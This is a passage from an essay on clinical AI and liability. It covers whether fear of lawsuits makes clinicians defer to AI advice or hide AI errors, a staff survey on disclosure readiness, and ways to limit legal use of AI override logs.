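A convincing test would ask clinicians for their own decision, show them the AI's advice, and then ask what they would do and what they believed was best. Researchers could tell a random half that a court might later see any disagreement with the AI. Clinicians in that half would be deferring if they chose a treatment they had just rated as worse. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes a pilot that did part of this by varying whether the AI's results on chest X-rays would be kept in the patient's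 file or deleted. The radiologists knew they were in a study and that nobody could sue them, so the pilot could not recreate the fear of a real lawsuit.

Hospitals can reduce the pressure before such a test is done. Lawton and colleagues want official guidance to state that clinicians don't have to defer to AI. They also recommend that, until product liability law changes, AI tools should give doctors relevant information, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending a treatment. Most doctors in their simulations preferred this. Doctors would then have no AI recommendation to override, although a high risk score may still feel like an instruction.

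### Whether fear keeps errors unreported

The case for blame-free review assumes that frightened staff stay silent. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among 109 people at one Romanian university and its hospitals and clinics. About two thirds were physicians, nurses or other clinical staff, and the rest were managers, lawyers and IT specialists. All participants took a 20-question test on the law that applies after an AI error. They also rated how confident they were in explaining and reporting such an error, and how much they would change their practice mainly to protect themselves.

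The average test score was 11.6. People who knew more law were more confident about disclosing an error (correlation 0.49, or about 0.4 among people in the same kind of job). More defensive people were somewhat less confident (correlation −0.27). Nurses had the lowest average scores for legal knowledge, confidence and access to reporting channels, which is worrying because they are often the first to see a tool fail on a ward.

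However, the 43 people who had already witnessed an AI error or near miss were both more defensive than their colleagues and more confident about disclosure, and they were better informed about how to report. They may have learned the procedures because they had needed them, or people who know the rules may be quicker to recognise an AI error. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

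The study also can't show whether fear reduces reporting, because Popa and colleagues didn't count reports. Their measure of reporting readiness covers whether staff think they have access to forms, channels and oversight. A nurse could have all of these and still choose not to report an error. The study used a small convenience sample, and its legal test drew partly on the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. A hospital group could test the effect of fear directly by promising staff protection from discipline at some randomly chosen sites, then comparing the number of reports with the number of errors that reviewers find at every site.

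According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the ethicist Daniel Sokol wrote in September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of UK doctors had also received complaints about doctors misusing AI. These cases could make staff more careful, more secretive or both.

### The conflict over override logs

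Investigators want a record of each override, showing what the AI recommended, what the clinician did and why. The same record could be shown to a disciplinary panel or a jury. One physician Mansi and Riedl interviewed imagined a lawyer asking why she had rejected a recommendation and how well she knew the relevant guidelines. She was "a little concerned about how this data would be used".

A written record can also protect the clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports Sokol's advice that clinicians write down why they accept or reject an AI's recommendation. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a clinician who departs from the AI reasonably and openly should not be liable, and an explanation written at the time is the best proof that she did so. But if the software requires a reason only for overrides, accepting becomes quicker as well as safer for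 her. A hospital could avoid this by also asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances.

Legislators and hospitals could limit the use of the log in several ways:

| Approach | Can investigators learn who overrode the AI and why? | Can her employer use it against her? | Can a patient's lawyer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal privilege for the whole log | Yes | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | No |
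| Legal privilege for the review only | Yes | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | The log, but not what she told reviewers |
| Removal of names | Only what happened | Not easily | Yes, if other records identify her |
| Limits on employers' use | Yes, if a safety team has access | No | Yes |

Legal privilege, which keeps material out of court, would harm patients the most if it covered the whole log. A patient whose doctor dismissed a correct alert might never learn that the alert existed. Privilege could also hurt the doctor if it stopped her from using her own note in her defence. Protecting only the later review is a better compromise and is closer to existing US law, which shields some safety analysis but not the original medical record. This lets staff speak freely to investigators, but it won't reassure a doctor who mainly fears that the jury will see the override.

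If a hospital removes names from override records, it can still see that staff reject 90% of a tool's alerts at night, which may be enough to identify a bad tool. But it can't ask the nurse what she saw in the patient, or notice that one doctor repeatedly dismisses correct warnings. On a small ward with one doctor on duty, the time of the override identifies her anyway. A hospital could replace names with codes and let only its safety team look them up, after serious harm or a repeated pattern, but staff would have to trust that team.

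Limits on employers would address the fear of discipline but not of lawsuits. The data rule in the Right to Override Act, for example, restricts the sharing of an individual's overrides except in malpractice cases. Strict limits would also rule out some useful supervision, such as the individual feedback that helped get Penda Health's clinicians in Kenya to heed more alerts. A law could allow private coaching of that kind but bar managers from using the same figures to decide pay, shifts or dismissal, though a manager who has seen the figures may find it hard to ignore them.

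If a log does reach court, it should include the AI's error rate. Suppose a hospital's software checks 1,000 brain scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It correctly flags 18 of those and wrongly flags 98 scans without a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses one of those 116 flags with no other information will be right 84% of the time. A log entry of "AI flagged bleed, radiologist disagreed" makes her look careless, but the Brown experiment suggests that jurors judge a radiologist less harshly once they know how often the AI is wrong. The hospital would have to measure that rate on its own patients and keep it up to date, because few clinicians could do so themselves after being sued.
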